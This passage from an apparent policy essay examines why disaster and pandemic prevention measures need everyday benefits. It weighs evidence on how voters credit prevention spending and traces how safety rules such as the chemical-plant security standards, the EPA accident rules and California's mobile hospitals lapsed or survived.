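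For catastrophic risk, the biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a disaster measure. WRI's sample includes a Chinese project for modern farming, irrigation and waste treatment, whose expected gains in productivity and resilience exceed the flood losses it would avoid. Tanner and colleagues admit that it is often a matter of perspective whether such a project is a disaster measure with development benefits or a development measure with disaster benefits. Rising and colleagues point out that many co-benefits would have arisen without climate change, and that a measure with large co-benefits may do little to reduce the risk. A figure of 65% for a sample like this is therefore weak evidence about a rule written to prevent a catastrophe.

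### Clean indoor air

Cleaner indoor air is a closer comparison for regulation than a farm project financed by a development bank, because building codes and workplace rules could require it. Building owners can bring in more outside air, filter the air already in the room, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate germs.

Some advocates justify biosecurity measures by what they call peacetime benefits. They worry most about a severe airborne pandemic, when governments would suddenly want masks, air purifiers and ultraviolet lamps in huge numbers. A stockpile would help, but it has weaknesses even if nothing in it spoils. Manufacturers without regular orders can't expand quickly, and in 2020 they took many months to raise production of high-grade masks. Few people would know how to install the equipment. Designs would stay poor and expensive because nobody was using them.

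If perhaps a tenth of rooms had air-cleaning equipment when a pandemic began, the factories and installers would already exist, and the public would be used to the machines. Owners won't buy on that scale to prepare for a pandemic that may be decades away, but they might to reduce colds, flu and days off work.

Everyday use of air-cleaning equipment increases the share of pandemic risk that the equipment removes, because it keeps the industry going. This makes for a better argument than adding the everyday benefits to the pandemic benefits. A regulator who left the pandemic out of the calculation would therefore require too little clean air, and one who relied on a stockpile would get less protection than one would expect from the number of machines.

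The size of the everyday benefit is much less clear. The National Engineering Policy Centre puts the cost of seasonal flu in Britain at £8 billion a year. If cleaner air in shared buildings prevented a tenth of that, it would save £800 million a year, before counting colds or asthma. The tenth is only an illustration, and the true share depends on how often people are infected in the rooms that get the equipment, rather than at home or on a crowded bus.

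School absences raise the same difficulty. Suppose a school district loses $50 in funding for each day a pupil is absent. Preventing one absence per pupil each year in a class of 25 would save the district $1,250 a year, which a superintendent could compare with the price of an air cleaner. For society as a whole, the $50 is mostly a transfer, because whoever funds the school keeps the money the district loses. The real gains are the child's health and schooling and the parent's day at work, which are harder to price.

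Employers have no reliable figure for the sick days or healthcare costs that a given air-cleaning system would save them. Advocates still point to the experience of Germantown Friends School in Philadelphia in 1937. Researchers could now install air cleaning in randomly chosen kindergartens and compare their absences with those at other kindergartens over several winters. Parents would notice without any statistics if absences fell by half, but detecting a 3% drop would require a large trial, and a benefit that small would make expensive equipment hard to defend on everyday grounds.

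### Spare vaccine capacity

Spare factories for pandemic vaccines have almost no everyday use. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) estimate that a programme to keep enough capacity ready to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards.

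To estimate how often the factories would be needed, they used records of epidemics since 1600 to work out how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones. They used the most recent 20 years of the data to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together, these give a yearly chance of about 1% for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They capped severity at the highest credible death rate for the 1918 flu, which is cautious because including even deadlier pandemics would make preparation more valuable.

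They then added up the deaths, lost output and lost schooling that pandemics of each size would cause, and found an expected loss of $712 billion a year. The programme has an expected net gain of more than $500 billion in present value compared with waiting to build factories until a pandemic starts. The United States would gain about $61 billion if it built capacity for its own population alone.

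All of that gain comes from vaccinating people sooner in a pandemic. At the study's 4% discount rate, the programme's costs have a present value of $185 billion. On these figures, it would break even if pandemics came at a little over a quarter of the assumed rate, with one on the scale of COVID-19 about every 390 years. WRI's average project yields far more benefit in a year without a disaster, but few of those projects would break even without their everyday benefits if disasters were that much rarer than forecast.

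The programme needs a reliable buyer. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that, during COVID-19, having capacity for 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months earlier would have been worth $1.3 trillion, far more than the vaccine companies were earning. Companies therefore have too little reason to build spare factories themselves. A government would have to pay $5 billion a year through decades in which voters saw no benefit.

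### What makes everyday benefits likely

These cases suggest three features to look for in a proposed measure: people use it all the time, the hazard it addresses has an everyday version, and it produces information that someone can act on at once. The table assesses six measures on these features. The entries are judgements about where everyday benefits are likely, not how large they are.

| Measure | Use in quiet years | Everyday version of the hazard | Information useful at once |
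|---|---|---|---|
| Road on a flood embankment | Daily traffic | Seasonal floods | None |
| Clean indoor air | Daily | Colds and seasonal flu | Little |
| Local weather and flood warnings | Daily forecasts | Ordinary storms and dry spells | Yes |
| Cyclone shelter that doubles as a school | Daily lessons | Lesser storms | None |
| Hospital reinforced against a great earthquake | None from the reinforcement | Small earthquakes, in some places | Little |
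| Spare vaccine capacity | None while it stays spare | Seasonal flu, if the factories switch to it | None |

Everyday use has to stop when the emergency comes. A road tunnel in Kuala Lumpur doubles as a storm drain, and its operators close it to traffic once or twice a year to let floodwater through, which drivers can tolerate. A vaccine factory that made other medicines between emergencies would be harder to clear because patients would depend on those medicines, and if it could not switch quickly, it would no longer provide spare capacity. Where the two uses are compatible, everyday use also reveals faults. Teachers who use a cyclone shelter as a school will notice a leaking roof well before a cyclone comes, whereas a freezer full of emergency drugs can fail without anyone noticing.

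An everyday version of a hazard helps justify a disaster measure only if the measure works against both. Drains built for a great flood also carry away ordinary rain, but a vaccine against a new virus does nothing for seasonal flu, even if the two diseases have similar symptoms. Analysts can also check whether a measure works by tracking frequent small events, without waiting for a large one.

Information can be valuable even when the hazard is rare, if it changes a decision someone is already making. In Bangladesh, a pilot scheme combined flood, storm and drought warnings with kiosks and display boards that give farmers weather and water information. WRI expects it to raise farmers' incomes as well as reduce their losses. An alarm only for the worst flood in a century would give farmers nothing to act on in most years. Officials can also use information about risk before a disaster happens.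 When Colombia examined the debts its government might one day face, it found that natural disasters ranked second, after lawsuits, and a finance ministry can budget for that in advance.

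## Why voters and officials give little credit for prevention

Suppose a mayor can build a flood wall along a river that floods about once in 50 years. Taxpayers see the cost immediately. The chance of a flood during a four-year term is about 8%, so the mayor will most likely have to defend the expense at re-election before the wall has prevented any damage. If a flood does come and the wall holds, few residents will know how much water it kept out of their homes. A mayor who builds nothing will probably also serve a term without a flood, and if one comes, that mayor can get news coverage for opening shelters and handing out aid.

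A road along the top of the wall would give the first mayor something to open before the election. Whether that would help depends on why voters give so little credit for prevention. Voters may not want prevention, or they may want it but never hear about it. Officials may also wrongly believe that voters don't care about it.

### The prophet's paradox

In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." He notes that people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, and asks how much credit he would have received for avoiding it. Successful prevention can even count against the people who gave the warning, because those who put up with a quarantine and then see no pandemic may doubt there was ever any danger.

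His example comes from a critic of his paper on pandemic preparation, who called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer exaggerated because the disaster never happened. It never happened partly because governments believed the warnings and agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which reduced the use of ozone-depleting substances.

One critic's mistake doesn't show how common that mistake is among the public. The ozone case also shows that governments sometimes act without much prospect of credit. The paradox concerns gratitude for past success, so a voter who has forgotten the ozone treaty can still want the government to prepare for the next pandemic.

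### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

The best-known evidence on how voters respond to disaster spending comes from US presidential elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared the vote in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county during the three years before each election from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

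They then estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when that county had received more money. Their model controls for the national swing, lasting differences between counties, recent disaster damage and the party's result there in the previous election.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Spending per person before the 1988 election | $5.00 | $1.41 |
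| Spending per person before the 2004 election | $68.18 | $0.53, without firefighting grants |
| Change in the vote for the president's party when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | Up 0.77 points | Down 0.23 points, statistically no different from zero |

Healy and Malhotra estimated that about $27,000 of relief spending wins one vote. They found no detectable effect for preparedness spending, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than 0.1 points. They concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure".

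To estimate what this costs the public, they compared preparedness spending with later disaster damage. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle nationally, so a 1% increase in spending saved about $49 million. That increase cost $6.7 million, so each additional dollar saved $7.37 in a single four-year cycle.

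The savings continue in later cycles, but defences wear out and later savings are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra allowed 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest. At those rates, the first cycle's $7.37 is worth about $5 at the time of spending. Each later cycle's savings are worth about a third less than those of the cycle before, so the total comes to about $15.

That figure is widely cited but quite uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105% implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over everything the government funded, so the next dollar would save less if officials chose the most urgent projects first. Even $3 would be a good return, though, and the calculation leaves out any everyday benefits.

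The voting results are only observational evidence, because the money wasn't distributed at random. Counties got 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the last election. The model adjusts for that earlier vote, but it can't adjust for everything that might bring a county both federal money and a swing towards the president.

A bigger problem is that we can't tell from votes what voters knew. The federal government spent less than $1 a person a year on preparedness, and most people had probably never heard of the programmes. The same election results could come from voters who dislike prevention or from voters who would reward it if they knew who had paid for it. Healy and Malhotra did check some other explanations. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, so the lack of credit wasn't simply due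 to benefits arriving under a later president. Larger projects also did no better than small ones. But the researchers had no measure of news coverage, which is how most voters would have learned about either kind of spending.

### What voters want when someone asks them

Surveys can measure preferences more directly. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those given no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. The researchers treated this as a sign of limited support, because preparedness prevents much more damage per dollar. But in the spending data from 1985 to 2004, preparedness received about 6% of the federal total for the two purposes, one-eighth of the share the median respondent wanted.

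People who reported being affected by a disaster in the past ten years did not clearly give more to preparedness than others did, and neither did people in counties with high recorded damage or injuries. This gives some reason to doubt that another catastrophe would lead the public to value preparedness more.

Learning about the benefits of preparedness increased people's support for funding it. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their sample that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents gave $5.25 million more to preparedness than the uninformed group, whose average was $44.4 million. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats, but larger among people who cared less about the environment, who may have known less about prevention to begin with. The 12% increase is modest for such a dramatic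 claim, and respondents answered right after reading it.

The same respondents also considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. The researchers randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. On a 100-point scale, support at the lowest price was less than five points higher than at the highest. People seem to have judged the idea of protection more than the return on it, so a government is unlikely to change opinion much by publishing a better cost-benefit ratio.

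Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, found a similar effect of information in public health. They ran two online experiments during the COVID-19 period, with more than 3,400 respondents in all. Evidence that preparedness works increased support for it, even among people who initially believed that public health programmes were ineffective.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the strongest challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and repeated some of the questions with 2,104 in 2023, after attention to COVID-19 had faded. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30% had brought it up in their own words,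 so respondents weren't just agreeing with an option that sounded good. About as many, 33%, had brought up relief.

Each respondent also rated a hypothetical governor running for re-election, who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. The survey stated that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending increased the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. On the full scale of voting intentions, raising prevention spending increased support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

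This is the opposite of what happened in real presidential elections, most likely because the survey told people what the governor had done. In a real campaign, that information competes for attention with everything else voters hear. The survey's wording may also have helped, because Gilens and colleagues described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which makes success sound certain. A real flood wall might fail, or the flood might not come for a century.

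They also found that between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved nine of 11 statewide referendums on preparing for natural disasters, a rate of 82%, compared with 75% for legislative referendums generally. Eleven votes are too few for that difference to mean much, and legislatures tend to hold referendums they expect to win. But the results do show that voters don't generally refuse to pay for preparation. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, a slightly higher share than a poll had predicted two weeks earlier. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the year before, and supporters cited it in their ballot argument.

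In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to fear punishment at the polls for spending on prevention. He adds that the spending must not be wasteful, that the project should have support from both parties, and that officials should explain the human suffering it would avoid. Those conditions are demanding, and survey answers about a hypothetical governor can't prove that real governors would be safe from punishment. The surveys are much better evidence that voters like prevention than that they will reward it.

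Gilens and colleagues compare disaster prevention with national defence, which has strong public support even though it also lacks obvious everyday benefits in peacetime. This is evidence against the claim that people lose interest in any protection that only prevents harm. But military bases and contracts also bring jobs to many districts, and local politicians fight hard to keep them, so support for defence may not depend on protection alone.

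### What officials believe about voters

If voters do want prevention, politicians may be misreading them. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor (2022) compared voters' views with state legislators' beliefs about them. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on their research, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. The researchers showed respondents what their state spent on preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the state's past disaster losses. On average, respondents thought spending on both should be about six times as high. People can easily ask for more of everything in a survey, but legislators did not expect them to support preparedness as strongly as relief.

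Correcting that belief might not be enough. The legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted, but they gave less weight to support for preparedness than to support for relief. They may have had good reason, since the presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 show that relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't. Relief recipients also know exactly what they stand to lose and will call their representative about it, while most of the people a flood wall will protect don't know they will benefit.

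Two other studies suggest that officials' expectations matter. In Canada, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found that local politicians who believed that voters look beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. This is only a correlation, and politicians who favour such investment may simply assume that voters agree with them. In an experiment, Mullin and Hansen (2022) told some local officials in the United States that a local newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. This publicity, although about a failure, made those officials more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

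The three possible obstacles are connected. Officials who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicize it. Voters who don't hear about it can't reward it, so the election results confirm what the officials expected. Gilens and colleagues suggest an explanation along these lines, and it fits both the surveys and the voting data better than the view that voters don't care. But nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the underinvestment. Even well-informed voters might rank prevention far below the economy when they choose a president.

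### What a visible everyday benefit could change

Everyday benefits are most likely to help by making voters aware of a preventive measure. Residents whose street used to flood every winter will notice when it stops, and they may ask who fixed the drains. Their thanks could also give officials evidence that the spending is popular. Everyday benefits would do less to persuade people who already know about a measure and object to its cost. And residents would be thanking officials for the dry street, because they still couldn't see the catastrophe that the drains might one day prevent.

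None of the studies discussed so far directly tests whether adding an everyday benefit to a preventive measure changes how people vote, and the nearest evidence is mixed. A direct test would compare how people vote when the same measure is presented with and without the benefit.

Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won none, even though people could see the results. This suggests that visibility may not be enough when a benefit is shared. Cleaner air in schools and offices is both shared and hard to see, so it could do even worse. The researchers couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness money did.

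Voters may have given more credit for a federal programme called Project Impact. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in the counties involved than elsewhere. President Clinton's administration chose the communities, so they may have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote. If the programme did win votes, local participation could be the reason, even if the programme brought no everyday benefits.

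Uji et al. came closest to testing co-benefits in an experiment. They asked 1,484 Californians about burying power lines, which would reduce outages from wildfires and storms but probably raise household bills. Some respondents read that buried lines would help the move away from fossil fuels, others that outages burden poor households, and others that the United States lagged behind Western Europe. None of these messages raised support, and the one about fossil fuels lowered it. So adding a co-benefit to the case for a measure can reduce support, perhaps because it brings in a second political dispute. But none of the messages was about an everyday benefit to the respondents themselves. Support was higher among people who had suffered more outages in the past year and people within 200 miles of property damage from extreme weather. These are correlations, and they concern support for a policy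 rather than votes for a politician. Bechtel and Mannino, by contrast, found no clear effect of living through a disaster.

California temporarily barred insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no average electoral gain for incumbents, though they gained modestly where insurers had caused little disruption before. Keeping one's insurance is a valuable personal benefit, but here too the benefit was something that didn't happen, in this case a cancelled policy.

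Some local governments already combine protection with improvements people can use. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that 75% of Houston voters reapproved a fund for drainage and street repairs after a disastrous hurricane. We can't tell from the vote how much of that support came from the appeal of better streets and how much from the memory of the hurricane. Los Angeles County voters accepted a tax on paved surfaces to pay for stormwater works that would also reduce pollution and add to the water supply, but supporters had dropped a similar measure in 2013 because of strong opposition.

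## How safety rules fade or survive when no disaster comes

A rule protects people from a catastrophe only if it is still in force when the catastrophe comes. Suppose the catastrophe has a yearly chance p, and legislators repeal the rule with a yearly chance h. The rule is in time if the catastrophe comes before the repeal or in the same year. A year passes with neither event with probability (1 − p)(1 − h), so the chance that the catastrophe comes in year t, with the rule still in force, is p × [(1 − p)(1 − h)]^(t − 1). Adding this up over all years gives

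Chance that the rule is in force when the catastrophe comes = p / (p + h − ph)

| Yearly chance of repeal | Average life of the rule | In force for a 1-in-100-year catastrophe | In force for a 1-in-500-year catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 9% | 2% |
| 3% | 33 years | 25% | 6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 50% | 17% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured h for rules against catastrophe. But if everyday benefits lowered the yearly chance of repeal from 10% to 3%, the rule would be nearly three times as likely to be in force when people needed it.

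Repeal also ends a rule's yearly costs, so a rule that lasts only ten years may still have been worth having. Early repeal is most wasteful when most of the spending comes at the start, as with a stockpile. The formula also leaves out the chance that legislators will restore a rule after repealing it. If each year they have a 10% chance of repealing a rule that is in force and a 5% chance of restoring one that has lapsed, the rule will be in force about a third of the time in the long run.

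### Ways for a rule to end

Safety rules can end in less visible ways than repeal. A legislature can write an end date into a law and then not renew it, or keep a programme on the books and stop funding it. Officials can also enforce a rule less strictly, often without announcing the change. Since 1986, for example, US law has provided for local committees that plan for chemical emergencies. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, cites a 2023 survey that counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown, so up to a third may have stopped working even though the law stayed the same.

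Companies usually know what a rule costs them. The EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal to relax its rule on chemical accidents would save small private firms an average of $87,400 each over ten years. People living near the plants might lose some protection against accidents, but few could say how much.

Attention also fades. George W. Bush launched a national pandemic plan in 2005, and officials worked on it intensively for about three years. It then became "increasingly difficult to justify the continued funding, staffing and attention", according to a news report quoted in Alex Tabarrok's *A Pandemic Trust Fund* (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2020). A programme that does nothing for anyone in an ordinary year may also have no group that would miss it.

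### A security programme that expired

In 2007 the US government began enforcing the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which were meant to stop terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals. High-risk plants had to write security plans that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, staff vetting and incident reports. About 3,300 plants were in the programme when its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023.

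The House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend the programme for two years. Shortly before the recess, opponents in the Senate then blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). In a speech that day, Senator Rand Paul said that the programme burdened businesses, discouraged new ones from entering the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies.

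The complaint about duplication had some basis. In 2021, government auditors compared the programme with eight other federal chemical security programmes and found that six had some requirements that overlapped with it at certain plants. But they also found possible gaps, and the expiry ended the parts of the programme that had no overlap. Plants can still maintain protections such as fences voluntarily, but they can no longer have the government check their staff against the federal terrorist watchlist.

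Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports that two of the industry's main trade associations wanted Congress to keep the programme, so pressure from the companies that bore the cost does not explain the lapse. The associations' members had already paid for the security measures, and some may not have wanted new competitors to avoid the same expense. Four months after the lapse, Murray wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, a post for the agency that ran the programme, that the country had no regulatory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years.

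The absence of attacks gave legislators little help in judging what they would lose. A database that the EPA cites contains no terrorist attacks on the chemical and process industries in North America since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Good security could explain the lack of attacks after the programme began in 2007, but the attacks had stopped decades earlier.

### A chemical-accident rule that keeps changing

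The EPA's Risk Management Program deals mainly with accidents. Since 1996 the agency has required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards and plan for emergencies, and most of them must also check their own compliance every three years. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, it added a rule that after a serious accident, a plant would have to hire an independent auditor and look for the root cause, such as years of poor maintenance behind a broken valve.

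| Date | What the EPA did |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Adopted the audit and root-cause duties, among others |
| December 2019 | Rescinded them |
| March 2024 | Restored them, with a compliance date of May 2027 |
| March 2025 | Announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule |
| February 2026 | Proposed to drop the audits or to limit them |

The EPA gave security risks, regulatory consistency and cost as its reasons for the 2019 decision. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's account of the changes, notes that plants had until 2021 or 2022 to comply, so the decision removed the main new duties before they took effect. The 2024 rule again gave plants about three years to comply. No plant has yet had to comply with the audit duty, which the EPA first adopted nearly a decade ago.

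The 2026 proposal would either rescind the audit duty entirely or keep it for ten years for plants that have two accidents within five years. It does not cut the root-cause duty, which the EPA cites as a reason some plants may not need an outside auditor after an accident. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the proposal had drawn about 31,000 comments and that a final rule was likely late in the year. The EPA had not issued one by early December.

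The agency's main objection to the audits is a lack of data showing that compulsory audits improve compliance. Cost can't be the main reason for dropping them, since they account for between $1.9 million and $7.5 million of the roughly $235 million to $240 million a year that the agency expects the whole proposal to save. The agency also says its own changes of position have created uncertainty for companies. But those changes are partly why the data are missing, since an agency can't measure the effect of a duty it withdraws before anyone has to comply.

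The ten-year option would let the EPA collect that evidence. It would also give the audits an end date, so a future administration could end them by doing nothing.

There was a good case that this rule had everyday benefits, because chemical accidents are common. EPA records show that 757 plants had at least one reportable accident between 2014 and 2023, and 177 of them had more than one. Of the 801 plants that had an accident in the previous decade, 35% had another within ten years. If an outside audit prevented even a modest share of these repeat accidents, it would be useful in years without a catastrophe. The danger is also visible to the public. LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, an opinion article, describes a near miss in greater Los Angeles in May 2026, when a tank threatened to explode and 50,000 residents had to leave their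 homes.

### Hospitals that California never used

In 2006, California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million as part of a much larger plan that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed because of avian flu. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader" reported at the time that the plan included nearly 7,200 ventilators and would also prepare the state for earthquakes, floods, tsunamis and bioterrorism.

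By 2011 the state had a $26 billion deficit and a new governor, Jerry Brown. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that Brown cut the $1.7 million that paid for fresh supplies and workers to set the hospitals up. This saved less than 0.01% of the deficit. The state also stopped paying to store and maintain its stockpile of supplies. An investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020) found that the hospitals lost their funding before the state ever used them.

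*CA Dismantled Its Mobile Hospital System, Ventilator, Respirator Stockpiles in 2011* (2020), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState, attributes to Brown the remark that the programmes were for "a potential influenza pandemic which did not occur". If Brown did give that reason, he was wrong, because a flu pandemic had occurred in 2009, though it was milder than officials had feared.

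The Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) argued for keeping the state's mobile hospitals, pointing out that 75% of California's hospitals were in earthquake zones and that nearly 600 hospital buildings could collapse in an earthquake. That was a good reason, but the benefit again depended on a disaster. California had no catastrophe that required the mobile hospitals between 2006 and 2011, so they went unused despite having several possible uses. A later *California Focus* column in the Sonoma Index-Tribune recalled that the programme had received almost no notice while it existed.

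The recession did limit what the state could spend. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Brown's Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later* notes that the same budget also cut schools, universities and health care for the poor, as part of reductions of more than $11 billion. Millions of people used those services every day, which probably kept them from being closed altogether but did not prevent the cuts. The article criticizes Brown mainly because the hospitals' funding did not come back in later years.

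California eventually rebuilt its supplies, and KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close* describes both the state's use of a pandemic stockpile against bird flu and its history of swinging back and forth on preparedness. A government that drops protection in quiet years and buys it again after a scare may pay the start-up costs twice and still be unprepared when the next pandemic begins.

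### Rules that outlasted their crisis

Many emergency measures last for generations. In 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine is effective as well as safe before they can sell it. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, had just caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. The requirement is still in force more than 60 years later, although most people in the United States today have no memory of the scandal.

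The drug law has survived even though it may have kept many drugs from being developed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, a figure that other researchers dispute. Patients who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed are unlikely to know it, so they can't easily object. Much of the law's harm is as hard to see as the benefits of prevention usually are, which makes the law easier to keep.

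The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments generally grow during crises and then shrink only part of the way back. Officials and businesses come to depend on the new arrangements, and the public gets used to them. In 1943, the United States began requiring employers to withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do this today. Withholding is useful to the government in ordinary times because it brings in money every payday.

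Some emergency powers persist without any everyday use. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War, and President Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime. Such a power costs almost nothing to keep and stays available until someone removes it. California's hospitals, by contrast, needed fresh supplies every year, so the hospitals could disappear without a law abolishing them.

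Higgs chose prominent examples, and prominent emergency powers may be unusually durable. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by following more than 800 state policies decided by close referendums in the United States since 1900. Whether a measure receives 49.9% or 50.1% of the vote is largely luck, so the measures that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed. The vote therefore probably caused any large difference between the two groups decades later. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing makes a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

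The 40-point gap compares policies that passed with measures that failed, and it isn't a survival rate because some of the failed measures became law later. But it does mean that at least 40% of the policies that passed are in effect. If 40% survive for 100 years, the yearly chance of repeal is about 0.9%. A safety rule with the same chance of repeal would have a 53% chance of still being in force when a once-in-a-century catastrophe came.

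Safety rules may not last as long, since these referendums covered many subjects and voters can make some measures hard for a legislature to undo. Freitas-Groff also found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and in referendums abroad. None of those groups includes agency rules like the EPA's, which a new administration can rewrite without a vote in Congress, or yearly budgets like the one that paid for California's hospitals.

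Two of the study's findings suggest that popularity may not make a rule's adoption matter more in the long run. Measures that directly affected more people, or that received more news coverage before the vote, persisted less. And in a simulation, the effect of passing a measure was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support, because such policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway. A rule with popular everyday benefits might therefore be easier to restore after a repeal, but it might also have been adopted eventually without its supporters' efforts.

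### Whether everyday benefits explain the difference

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms that serve the general public at the expense of narrower groups after the public stops paying attention. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress soon began adding new breaks and raising rates again. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines reorganized their businesses around open competition.

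Patashnik argues that public gratitude is a weak foundation for a reform. Reforms tend to last when they remove the means of reversing them, and when organizations make investments that would lose value if the old system returned. On this view, an everyday benefit helps a rule survive mainly if the people who receive it are organized enough to defend it and have made plans that depend on it.

| Measure | Everyday benefit | Who would lose from its removal in an ordinary year | What happened |
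|---|---|---|---|
| California's mobile hospitals | None | Almost nobody | Lost funding in 2011 |
| Security rules for chemical plants | Small, perhaps less theft | Companies that had already paid for security | Expired in 2023 |
| EPA accident programme of 1996 | Fewer ordinary accidents | Workers and people living near plants | Still in force |
| EPA audit duty of 2017 | Perhaps fewer repeat accidents | Nobody yet, because it had not taken effect | Rescinded, restored and reopened |
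| US drug law of 1962 | Better evidence about every new medicine | Doctors, patients and established drug companies | Still in force |

Both the hospitals and the audit duty fit Patashnik's account. The EPA could promise fewer accidents, but when it first withdrew the audit requirement, no company had built its procedures around the audits and no community had benefited from them. Long compliance periods make a new duty easier for companies to accept, but they also give opponents years to undo it before anyone depends on it. If the audits had begun in 2018, the EPA might have learned whether they prevented accidents, which would have given later administrations better evidence to argue over.

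The EPA's 1996 programme has lasted through five changes of president, but everyday benefits may have contributed little to its survival. Congress ordered the EPA to issue such a rule, so the agency can't simply abolish it. Many of the same plants must also follow a very similar standard from workplace regulators, so repealing the EPA's version would save them less than its full cost.

The anti-terrorism programme is harder to reconcile with the theory. Companies had invested in it, their associations defended it and nearly the whole House voted to keep it. That support would probably have been enough to stop a repeal, since defenders would only have needed to block the bill in one chamber. Because the programme had an end date, they had to pass a bill in both chambers to keep it. The end date seems to have mattered more than the support, and a programme with much larger everyday benefits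 could have lapsed in the same way.

These cases can't show how much everyday benefits reduce the chance of repeal. They are known failures and known survivors, and they differ not only in everyday benefits but also in cost, legal form and the state of public finances. A proper test would follow a large sample of safety rules from the year each was adopted, rate their everyday benefits without looking at what happened later, and compare how long they lasted. Even then, survival would not prove that a rule was worth having. A legislature may be right to end a programme that duplicates others, and a bad rule can last because the companies it protects from competition defend it.

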